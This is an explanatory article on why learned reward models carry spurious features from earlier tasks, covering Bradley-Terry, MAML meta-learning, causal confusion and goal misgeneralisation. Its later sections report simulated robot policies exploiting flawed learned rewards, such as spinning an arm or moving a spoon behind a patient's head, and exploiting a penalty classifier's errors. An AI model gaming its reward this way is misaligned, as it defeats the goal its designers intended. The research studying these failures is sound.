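# Spurious features that reward models carry over from earlier tasks

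## Reward models and training across tasks

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text, with higher scores for the options people prefer. Engineers use it to train a second system, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Any flaw in the scores therefore affects the behaviour the system learns.

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so researchers often train a reward model on many earlier tasks and then adapt it to a new one with a small number of fresh judgements. A task here is one setting with its own preferences, such as a robot skill, a user or a language. The risk is that the model carries over patterns that don't apply to the new task. For example, if the clips people preferred in every earlier robot task happened to show a slow-moving arm, the model may learn to score slowness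 highly. A handful of judgements on a new task, where nobody cares about speed, may not be enough to undo that. Slowness is then a spurious feature, meaning a property that predicted preference in the old data but does not affect what people prefer in the new task.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward functions can be hard to write by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that must clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to construct the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple stand-in can lead to behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. Demonstrating the behaviour doesn't help if the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. People can still recognise good behaviour, so in their method a person watches two video clips, each a second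 or two long, and picks the better one. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than give numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r_\theta(A)$ for the score of option A, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

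$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(A)}}{e^{r_\theta(A)} + e^{r_\theta(B)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded judgements most probable. For a dataset $D$ of pairs in which the person preferred A, that means minimising the loss

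$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D) = -\sum_{(A,B) \in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\big).$$

If the model scores clip A at 2 and clip B at 1, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the person picks A, and $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the person picks B. Picking B also makes the correction to the scores nearly three times as large.

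The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless, but a more serious one arises because the person says which clip is better and not why. Two clips usually differ in many ways, and a reward based on any one of those differences may fit the person's choice. More comparisons rule out some of these rewards, but a neural network trained on a few dozen could still learn many different ones.

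Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, meets the same ambiguity when it looks for a reward function under which an expert's demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) optimal, and derives three algorithms for the problem. Infinitely many reward functions could explain the same expert, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). This may not matter to someone who only wants a competent imitator. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level even if it never recovers the expert's reward. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere. A common remedy, from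 Ziebart et al.'s *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), gives each course of behaviour a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward, and chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. With only two options, this distribution reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, so ideas transfer easily between the two approaches.

### Meta-training with MAML

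Training a neural-network reward model takes many comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, report that earlier methods needed thousands to tens of thousands for a single robot task, far more than people would be willing to give. To reduce this number, they use data from other tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a window. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each chatbot user as a task. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treat each language as a task and adapt with as few as 100 comparisons in the target language.

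These systems all build on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed MAML for any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Meta-training uses whole tasks as examples, rather than individual data points as in ordinary training, and optimises how well the model does on a task after a little learning.

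The procedure starts from a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, meaning the population from which the training tasks come, and from random parameters $\theta$. Each task $i$ has its own comparisons, which the designer splits into two sets with no overlap: a support set $S_i$ to learn from and a query set $Q_i$ to test on. Each round draws a batch of tasks. For every task in the batch, the inner update takes a gradient step on the support set:

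$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_i).$$

This is a rehearsal of what will happen on a new task. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\theta_i'$ holds the parameters adapted to task $i$. The outer update then measures how well each adapted model predicts the comparisons in its query set, and moves the starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta_i'; Q_i).$$

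The loss in the second equation depends on the adapted parameters $\theta_i'$, but the update changes $\theta$, the point from which they all set out. Its gradient therefore has to pass back through the inner step. By the chain rule, each task contributes

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; S_i)\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_i'; Q_i),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix makes the method costly, and Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that leaves it out.

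Cai and colleagues keep the query set separate because, if both updates used the same comparisons, a starting point could look good merely by making those comparisons easy to memorise. As written, Hejna and Sadigh's method uses one dataset for both updates, so it lacks this safeguard.

When the rounds end, the designer discards the adapted parameters and keeps only $\theta$, the shared initialisation. Cai and colleagues also keep a set of base reward functions $\phi_k$, and their reward for user $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k$. The outer update trains the starting weights and the base functions together, but only the weights change for a new user. The base functions therefore retain whatever they learned from earlier users, and the new user's comparisons can only change the weight on each one.

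Adaptation to a new task repeats the inner update on the new comparisons, usually for more steps. In the example of the two clips, suppose the score is a single parameter, initially 1, times a measurement that equals 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. A new user prefers B. One gradient step with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the parameter to about 0.63, and the predicted chance that A wins falls from 73% to 65%. The model still scores A higher, but further steps would continue to lower that chance. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) applied MAML to rewards inferred from demonstrations and found that performance on new tasks improved for up to 20 steps, even when meta-training had used only one. In Hejna and Sadigh's system, the person answers comparisons while the robot is still learning. Each time new answers arrive, the system resets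 the reward model to the shared initialisation and adapts it again on all the answers collected so far.

Unlike MAML, ordinary pretraining looks for parameters that already do well on all the earlier tasks together. Lin and colleagues use it as a comparison by setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes MAML's inner step and leaves everything else in place. *Grana* (2026), a reward model for long robot tasks, still uses ordinary pretraining on shorter tasks, and can then adapt to a different robot with ten labelled recordings. A good MAML initialisation may be mediocre on every task before adaptation, as long as a few training steps make it good on any of them. Those steps have to learn whatever differs between tasks, while whatever the training tasks share can be in the initialisation from the start.

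### The initialisation as a prior

After a few small gradient steps, the adapted model stays near its starting point unless the new data produce large gradients. In Bayesian statistics, a prior (a probability distribution over parameter values, held before seeing the data) has the same effect, because it draws the final estimate towards the values it favours. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that, for linear regression with squared error, a fixed number of gradient steps from $\theta$ gives exactly the most probable parameters under a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior centred on $\theta$.

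With a single parameter the algebra is short. Let $\phi^*$ be the value that fits the new data best, and let $h$ be the curvature of the loss, which is large if the data pin the parameter down firmly. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to $\phi^*$ by $1 - \alpha h$, so after $k$ steps the parameter stands at

$$\phi_k = \phi^* + (1 - \alpha h)^k (\theta - \phi^*).$$

If $\alpha h$ is 0.1, five steps leave 59% of the original distance and twenty steps leave 12%. A Gaussian prior with mean $\theta$ and variance $q$ would leave a share $1/(1 + hq)$, which matches the share left after $k$ steps when $q = \big((1-\alpha h)^{-k} - 1\big)/h$. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a narrow prior, and running longer has the same effect as a wider one. If $h$ is zero, the new data carry no information about the parameter, and the parameter stays at its initial value however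 long adaptation runs.

On this reading, the outer update estimates the centre of the prior from the earlier tasks, a practice statisticians call empirical Bayes.

The exact result does not apply to preference learning, which does not use squared error. For a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry loss has the form of logistic regression, and its curvature changes as the parameters move. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare gradient descent from zero with a solution that has a quadratic penalty for moving away from zero, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. When the penalty is matched to the number of steps, the two solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between roughly 0.59 and 3.4 times that of the other. Shifting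 the origin to $\theta$ gives the same bounds for movement from a shared initialisation. Because 45 degrees is a loose bound, the result supports using the prior only as a rough guide to a linear reward.

Even this guarantee fails in deep networks, because their loss is not convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation there, and think the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such prior. The interpretation is then only an analogy, which gives good reason to expect that a reward adapted from few comparisons will lean towards the earlier tasks, but cannot be used to calculate by how much.

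### The same-distribution assumption

Every method above assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Xu and colleagues state this assumption and describe it as standard in meta-learning. Hejna and Sadigh include it in their definition of the problem, where the new task is also drawn from $p(\mathcal{T})$.

The outer update lowers the average loss after adaptation over tasks from $p(\mathcal{T})$, which gives grounds for confidence only about further tasks from $p(\mathcal{T})$, and only about the average over them. The reward model can still fit a user with unusual tastes poorly when the average loss is low. For this reason, Cai and colleagues give extra weight in the outer update to users whose preferences are hard to learn.

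The assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks may not hold. Researchers don't draw robot skills at random from a well-defined population, and the ten benchmark tasks on which Hejna and Sadigh meta-trained are a small sample. With languages, the method is most useful for one with few recorded preferences, but that scarcity means it already differs from the languages that supply the training data. Hejna and Sadigh would expect a reward trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one on a task far enough outside the distribution.

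If the arm's slowness goes along with preference throughout $p(\mathcal{T})$, an initialisation that favours slowness is a reasonable starting point for the next task from $p(\mathcal{T})$, and starting points like this are why a few comparisons can be enough. If the next task comes from a different distribution, the same initialisation gives the reward model the wrong starting point. Meta-training would not have revealed this problem, because the query sets came from the same tasks as the support sets, and favouring slowness lowered the loss on all of those tasks.

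## What makes a reward feature spurious in a new task

The slow-moving arm shows that a feature is spurious only relative to a task. A definition also has to distinguish what people respond to from what merely appears alongside it, and ordinary comparisons often don't separate the two.

### Interventions on a feature

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes an easy mistake in testing whether a reward model favours a feature, such as cheerful text. Suppose someone compares the model's average score on positive and negative samples. If the negative samples also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference in averages mixes all three effects, and it can be large even if the model ignores sentiment. A better test compares two versions of the same text that differ only in sentiment. Changing one feature while holding everything else fixed is called an intervention.

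Reber and colleagues intervene on texts to study a reward model's scores. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same idea to the people who make the comparisons. They assume that each person has a potential choice for every pair of responses, including the pairs that person never sees.

Take an option $A$ and a feature $f$, and let $A_1$ and $A_0$ be versions of $A$ with and without the feature. The feature is causal in task $t$ if, for at least one option,

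$$P_t(A_1 \succ A_0) \neq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

People who don't care how fast a robot arm moves will pick the slow version of a clip over the fast one half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the split also gives the size of any preference. If people pick the slow version 73% of the time, they value it 1 unit more than the fast one.

The definition applies to single options because an average can hide an effect. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, responses have a best level of conciseness. Lengthening a curt answer improves it and lengthening a rambling one makes it worse, so the average effect of length could be zero even though people care about length.

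A feature is spurious in a task if it predicts preference in some data but is not causal in that task. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a simple example in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell in a simulated grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere.

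### When a spurious feature is inherited

The glass of water involves only one task. An inherited spurious feature has to meet three conditions:

1. It predicted preference in the training tasks.
2. It is not causal in the new task.
3. Its weight in the adapted reward comes from the earlier tasks and not from the new comparisons.

To check the third condition, an engineer can train two models on the same new comparisons with the same procedure, changing only the starting point. In the one-parameter case with squared error, adaptation leaves a share $s$ of the distance between the initial weight and the weight that best fits the new data. Two models that start from weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ therefore end up $s(\theta_a - \theta_b)$ apart, whatever the new data are. If one starts with a weight of 2 on slowness, the other starts with a weight of 0, and $s$ is 0.59, their final weights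 differ by 1.18, and only the starting points can explain that difference.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on ordinary reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained two language models, Llama and Gemma, on the same comparisons with the same settings, then used the resulting reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about relationships lower. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted.

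This is good evidence that a model's starting point can affect the reward it learns. It is weaker evidence about meta-training, because these starting points came from general language-model training rather than earlier preference tasks. The gap also doesn't show which model is wrong. We would need to know what people prefer before calling either model's leaning spurious.

### Three cases

Some features never caused people to prefer an answer, even in the earlier tasks, and response length may be one of them. Suppose the better answers in every earlier task were also longer, because more careful writers wrote more. People chose those answers for their quality, and padding a poor answer would not have won it any votes. A reward model trained on these tasks could still learn to give longer answers higher scores.

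Other features were causal in the earlier tasks but are not in the new one. A robot may need to grasp the handle to open a door, so people comparing clips of door-opening have a reason to prefer a firm grasp. But it can close the door just by pushing. Hejna and Sadigh found that their meta-trained reward encouraged grasping the handle in a door-closing task, even though slamming the arm into the door was enough.

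In the remaining case, the feature is relevant but has the wrong form. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a learned reward for feeding a patient used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Signed distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, so a reward equal to minus the signed distance gives −10 to a spoon 10 cm in front, 0 to a spoon at the mouth and +10 to a spoon 10 cm behind. As long as the spoon stays in front, this reward equals minus the absolute distance. Tien and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on a single task, but a shared initialisation could carry the same error into a new task where the spoon can get behind the head.

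Signed distance fits the definition of a spurious feature when absolute distance is held fixed. Moving the spoon changes what people prefer, so distance is causal. But if the spoon switches from front to back while the absolute distance stays at 10 cm, a person who cares only about distance has no reason to change their mind. Whether signed distance is spurious therefore depends on which other features the analyst holds constant.

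Rewarding length and rewarding signed distance are errors even on the earlier tasks. They went unnoticed because the query sets contained no padded answers and no spoons behind heads. Comparisons that included these cases would have shown that the reward did not match people's preferences, and an engineer could collect them before knowing anything about the new task.

A similar fix would not work for the handle. If an engineer edits a door-opening clip so that the robot loses its grip, people prefer the original, and the reward also scores it higher. Even perfect data on door-opening would only confirm that grasping matters for that task. To correct the reward, the engineer needs information about the new task, or training tasks varied enough to include some where grasping is irrelevant.

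The right correction also differs between these cases. Removing length from the reward does no harm if length never mattered. Grasping has to stay, with a weight that varies by task, because removing it would damage the reward for the next door-opening task. The feeding robot's reward needs the correct form of the distance feature, since removing distance altogether would leave the robot with no reason to approach the mouth.

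### Other ways for a reward to go wrong

Overfitting to the new comparisons can also produce a spurious feature. If the preferred answer in eight of ten new comparisons happens to contain a bulleted list, the adapted model may learn to reward lists. It could learn this from any initial weights, so the feature is not inherited from an earlier task. The distinction matters because longer adaptation tends to make overfitting worse but reduce the weight on an inherited feature.

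The usual check for overfitting is accuracy on unseen comparisons, but a reward model that relies on an inherited feature can pass it. If slow clips also tend to be the better ones in the new data, a reward based on slowness will predict the unseen choices well. Tien and colleagues ruled out overfitting because their learned rewards were highly accurate on unseen comparisons, but those rewards still produced bad behaviour.

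Inheriting a spurious feature is different from goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as training on an objective that does not accurately capture people's intentions or values. Suppose a developer wants useful answers but asks raters to pick the more thorough one. Length may then be a real cause of the raters' choices, and a reward model that favours it has learned what the developer asked for. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, whereas enough well-varied comparisons on the new task should remove an inherited spurious feature.

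Random errors by raters weaken the evidence about every feature. Suppose people would pick the slow clip 73% of the time, and one answer in ten is flipped at random. The recorded share falls to about 68%, and the estimated effect falls from 1 to about 0.78. If the true split is 50%, flipping answers leaves it at 50%, so random noise does not create a preference for slowness. In a set of ten comparisons, a few errors can still line up with some feature by chance, which is another case of overfitting.

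People's preferences sometimes depend on something the reward model cannot observe. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, receive answers with more jargon, and also like jargon more. If the data don't record who is an expert, a reward model may apply the experts' preference to everyone. More comparisons won't fix this unless they also record expertise or something that reveals it. When each user is a separate task, jargon is a causal feature in the experts' tasks. If most of the training users were experts and the new user is not, the learned preference for jargon is spurious in the new task, like the grasp on the door handle.

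Goal misgeneralisation is the concept closest to an inherited spurious feature, and the two are easy to confuse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its designers specified the right one. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is an agent trained on a platform game called CoinRun. The agent received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent could miss it and carry on to the end.

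The points in CoinRun were correct throughout training. Tien and colleagues note that preference learning lacks this true reward signal, and the learned reward itself can be wrong. If the coin's position varies, more training on the correct points teaches the CoinRun agent to go for the coin. The researchers who trained the agent found that misgeneralisation became less likely as they placed the coin at random more often. But a robot trained for longer on a reward that wrongly favours slowness will only get better at being slow.

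Both failures depend on training situations where two goals can't be told apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates game levels where the true goal and a proxy goal favor different behavior from levels where they favor the same behavior. Comparisons between clips can be divided in the same way. We can tell whether success or slowness mattered from a pair with a slow failure and a fast success, but not from a pair with a slow success and a fast failure.

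*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the general point that goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation can occur together. A reward with an inherited spurious feature gives the robot trained on it a misspecified goal, and the robot may then misgeneralise from that goal as well.

### Hard cases

If a chatbot user really does want long answers, length is causal for that user, and a reward model is right to score it highly even if the weight came entirely from earlier users. The feature is then inherited but not spurious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives response length as an example of an attribute irrelevant to reward. That is reasonable for a maths solution, which padding does not improve, but treating length as always irrelevant would be wrong for this user.

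Whether a feature is spurious depends largely on what the designer counts as the task. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert's personal preferences as a disturbance of a shared goal and try to infer a reward that is the same for all the experts. Cai and colleagues treat each user as a task and try to learn the personal preferences, so they would want to capture a taste for long answers that Ovinnikov and colleagues would want to remove.

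It is also hard to change only the length of an answer, because the extra words add content. Reber and colleagues use a language model to rewrite texts, and they accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and that the wording of the rewriting instruction determines which attribute changes. A user who likes long answers may actually want worked detail. If padding an answer doesn't change how much this user likes it, detail causes the preference and length is spurious.

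A second difficulty arises if the feature never varies in the new task. Suppose every clip shows the arm moving at the same slow speed. The reward model then adds the same amount for slowness to both clips in each comparison, so the amounts cancel and the inherited weight doesn't change. Whether slowness is spurious still has a definite answer, which depends on whether people would prefer a faster arm if they saw one, but the data cannot reveal it. Estimating a feature's effect from data without further assumptions requires every combination of features to have some chance of appearing, a condition that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call positivity and that these clips don't meet.

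Their experiment with ordinary reward models shows that accuracy drops well before variation disappears. They defined a reward from two scores, for truthfulness and instruction following, and trained models on data in which the scores were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on test data where the scores were negatively correlated fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

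If the robot that trains on this reward has only one speed, the untested weight on speed makes no difference and doesn't need fixing. But the robot may be able to change its speed, and then the weight starts to affect its behaviour.

Finally, a feature might be non-causal and yet reliable everywhere people will use the system. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so the brightness of the night is a fairly good guide to the tide, although brightening the night would not raise the tide. Statisticians call this correlation spurious, but many machine-learning researchers reserve the word for correlations that fail on new data. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang reviewed, 126 used a definition based on whether correlations generalise and only 12 used a causal one.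 Bell and Wang object that no correlation holds in every possible distribution, so anyone who defines spuriousness by generalisation has to say which distributions count.

For a reward model, those distributions have to include the behaviour that the reward itself encourages. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulation in which higher average speed went along with shorter commutes under ordinary driving. Training a controller to maximise average speed broke the correlation and made commutes worse than before. A correlate can be reliable enough for prediction, but a system rewarded for it has a reason to increase it in ways that don't serve the real goal. A correlate that held up even under that optimisation would still be spurious under the causal definition, but an engineer could safely leave it in the reward.

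## Causal confusion when a reward is learned from preferences

A reward model can learn a spurious feature from one task's comparisons alone, even if there are tens of thousands of them and every label is correct. This is a case of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on features that correlate with the target instead of those that cause it.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied the problem in systems that learn to copy an expert's actions. They give the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the expert's braking very well in the recordings. When the network drives the car, the light comes on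 only after the car has begun to brake, and the network drives badly.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input in five simulated control tasks and video games. All the imitators had almost no error on expert data held back from training. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with that extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

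The correlation holds in any recording of the expert, including the held-back ones. It breaks when the imitator takes control, because the imitator's own actions then determine what it sees next. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed the failure to covariate shift (a change in the inputs between training and use) instead of causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, since a change in the inputs harms a driver that watches the brake light far more than one that watches for pedestrians. The 2026 paper lists several forms of the problem and finds that no fix designed for one form has been shown to work on another.

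### High accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien and colleagues looked for the same problem in rewards learned from preferences, using three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward function, which the reward model had to recover from comparisons.

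To produce the comparisons, they trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so its behaviour ranged from excellent to useless. They paired each of the 324 recordings with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to choose the winner of each. The reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depended on, as well as irrelevant measurements such as joint angles.

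Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs. The first number in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate | Score under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
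| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate was only 5.7% with 780 comparisons, but made little difference in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13 to −43.

Poor behaviour could also come from policy training, if reinforcement learning never finds the behaviour that the reward scores highly. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both policies with the learned reward. If policy training had been at fault, the successful policy would have scored higher. Instead, it scored lower in all three tasks (last column of the table), so the reward itself was wrong.

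The same check gave a different result in HalfCheetah, a running task. With the largest dataset, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it at 191 and the better policy, trained on the true reward, at 816. The learned reward therefore ranked the two correctly, and the problem was in policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available in the reward model's input.

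These are small simulations in which the reward model takes at most a few dozen numbers as input, and no person made the comparisons. They show that causal confusion can persist despite plentiful, correct labels, but not how often it happens with human raters or large language models. The simulations also had no earlier tasks, so none of these spurious features were carried over from one.

### How optimisation exposes the error

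In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one touching the target. However, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the model had learned a small bonus for speed.

A little algebra shows how such a small bonus can be harmless in the test data and ruinous afterwards. Suppose the learned reward is $\hat r = r + wf$, where $r$ is the true reward, $f$ is the arm's speed and $w$ is the spurious weight. If recording A is truly better than recording B, the learned reward ranks them wrongly only when

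$$w\,(f_B - f_A) > r_A - r_B.$$

If $w$ is 0.1 and speeds in the recordings never differ by more than 5, the bonus can reverse the order only of pairs whose true rewards differ by at most 0.5, so accuracy may be very high. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 200 gets a bonus of 20, which can easily outweigh the reward it loses by missing the target.

In Feeding, the learned reward's signed distance is wrong only behind the mouth, a region missing from the recordings. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon into and even behind the head. In Itch Scratching, the reward model gave too much weight to movement in two of the arm's joints, and the robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch.

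Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise reward, which pushes it towards behaviour whose reward is too high. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often made true performance worse. The paper also derives a rule for stopping before that point.

Optimisation doesn't amplify every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a learned reward that is wrong only on a set of outputs $Z$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error, $T$ the length of training and $B$ the largest length of the vectors that represent the outputs. They prove that training on the learned reward and training on the true one give policies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other if the initial policy's probability of producing an output in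 $Z$ satisfies

$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Errors on sufficiently improbable outputs therefore do little harm, although longer training requires their probability to be exponentially smaller. The proof covers a simplified language model with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot arm, but it suggests why a speed bonus is dangerous. The bonus applies at every speed, so a policy can raise its score gradually all the way from normal movement to spinning. A bonus for longer answers could affect a chatbot in the same way.

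A reward that has produced one good policy may not produce another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers have mostly judged learned rewards by the agents trained alongside them. When McKinney and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting points, they found failures in both simple and continuous control tasks.

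Penalising the policy for moving outside the data covered by the comparisons did not help at any of the four penalty strengths Tien and colleagues tried. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the comparisons from those the policy produced, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, and the policy seems to have exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

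### What made the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs, the size of the reward model and the quality of the labels, and measured the effects in two ways. They used the same kind of classifier to estimate the divergence between the policy's states and actions and those in the comparisons. This estimate is zero if the two match. They also used EPIC, which measures the distance between the learned and true rewards over a chosen set of states and actions.

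In Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in, and removing them all improved it greatly. In Itch Scratching, removing them reduced the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a causal feature, the distance between spoon and mouth.

Larger reward models were not reliably better. Results improved steadily with network size only for Feeding with the largest dataset, and on the smallest dataset, larger networks led to worse policies. Tien and colleagues compared a larger network with a smaller one and found that the larger one was closer to the true reward on the comparison data (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states reached during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

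Errors in the labels had a similar effect. The researchers simulated four kinds of imperfect rater:

- one who chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities
- one who gave less weight to the early part of a recording
- one who skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor
- one who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time

Policies became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. For the first and third raters, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry rater mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Adding more of this rater's comparisons made the policy worse, even though the share of errors hardly changed.

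One possible reason is that a Bradley-Terry rater makes most mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality, which are also the pairs that could reveal a small spurious weight, by the inequality above. A few errors on these pairs might remove much of the evidence against the bonus for speed while barely affecting overall accuracy.

Hiding a causal feature did even more damage. In one version of Feeding, the reward model couldn't observe the food, and the policy trained on its scores brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe the food. The policy itself didn't need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward without that information succeeded 99.0% of the time. The 97.3% success rate is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the Feeding results evidently depend a good deal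 on the details of training.

Without information about the food, the model relied more on its remaining features, including a joint angle unrelated to the true reward. The divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7. Here the EPIC distance was already large on the comparison data, at 0.684, compared with 0.165 when all the causal features were visible. An engineer could not use this distance as a warning because computing it requires the true reward.

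Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the model received every causal feature and no irrelevant ones, and the labels were perfect. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs included the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that simple correlations lasting through a whole recording are easier to learn than a cause that depends on several measurements at once.

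### Held-out accuracy as a test

Comparisons held out from training normally come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlations. In Feeding, recordings with the spoon in front of the face could not show that the reward used the wrong kind of distance, however many there were.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which starts from Tien and colleagues' finding, gives a similar example. If a person wants the large box and the large box is always red in the comparisons, a reward for redness ranks the boxes correctly in those comparisons but fails when the robot encounters a large blue box beside a small red one.

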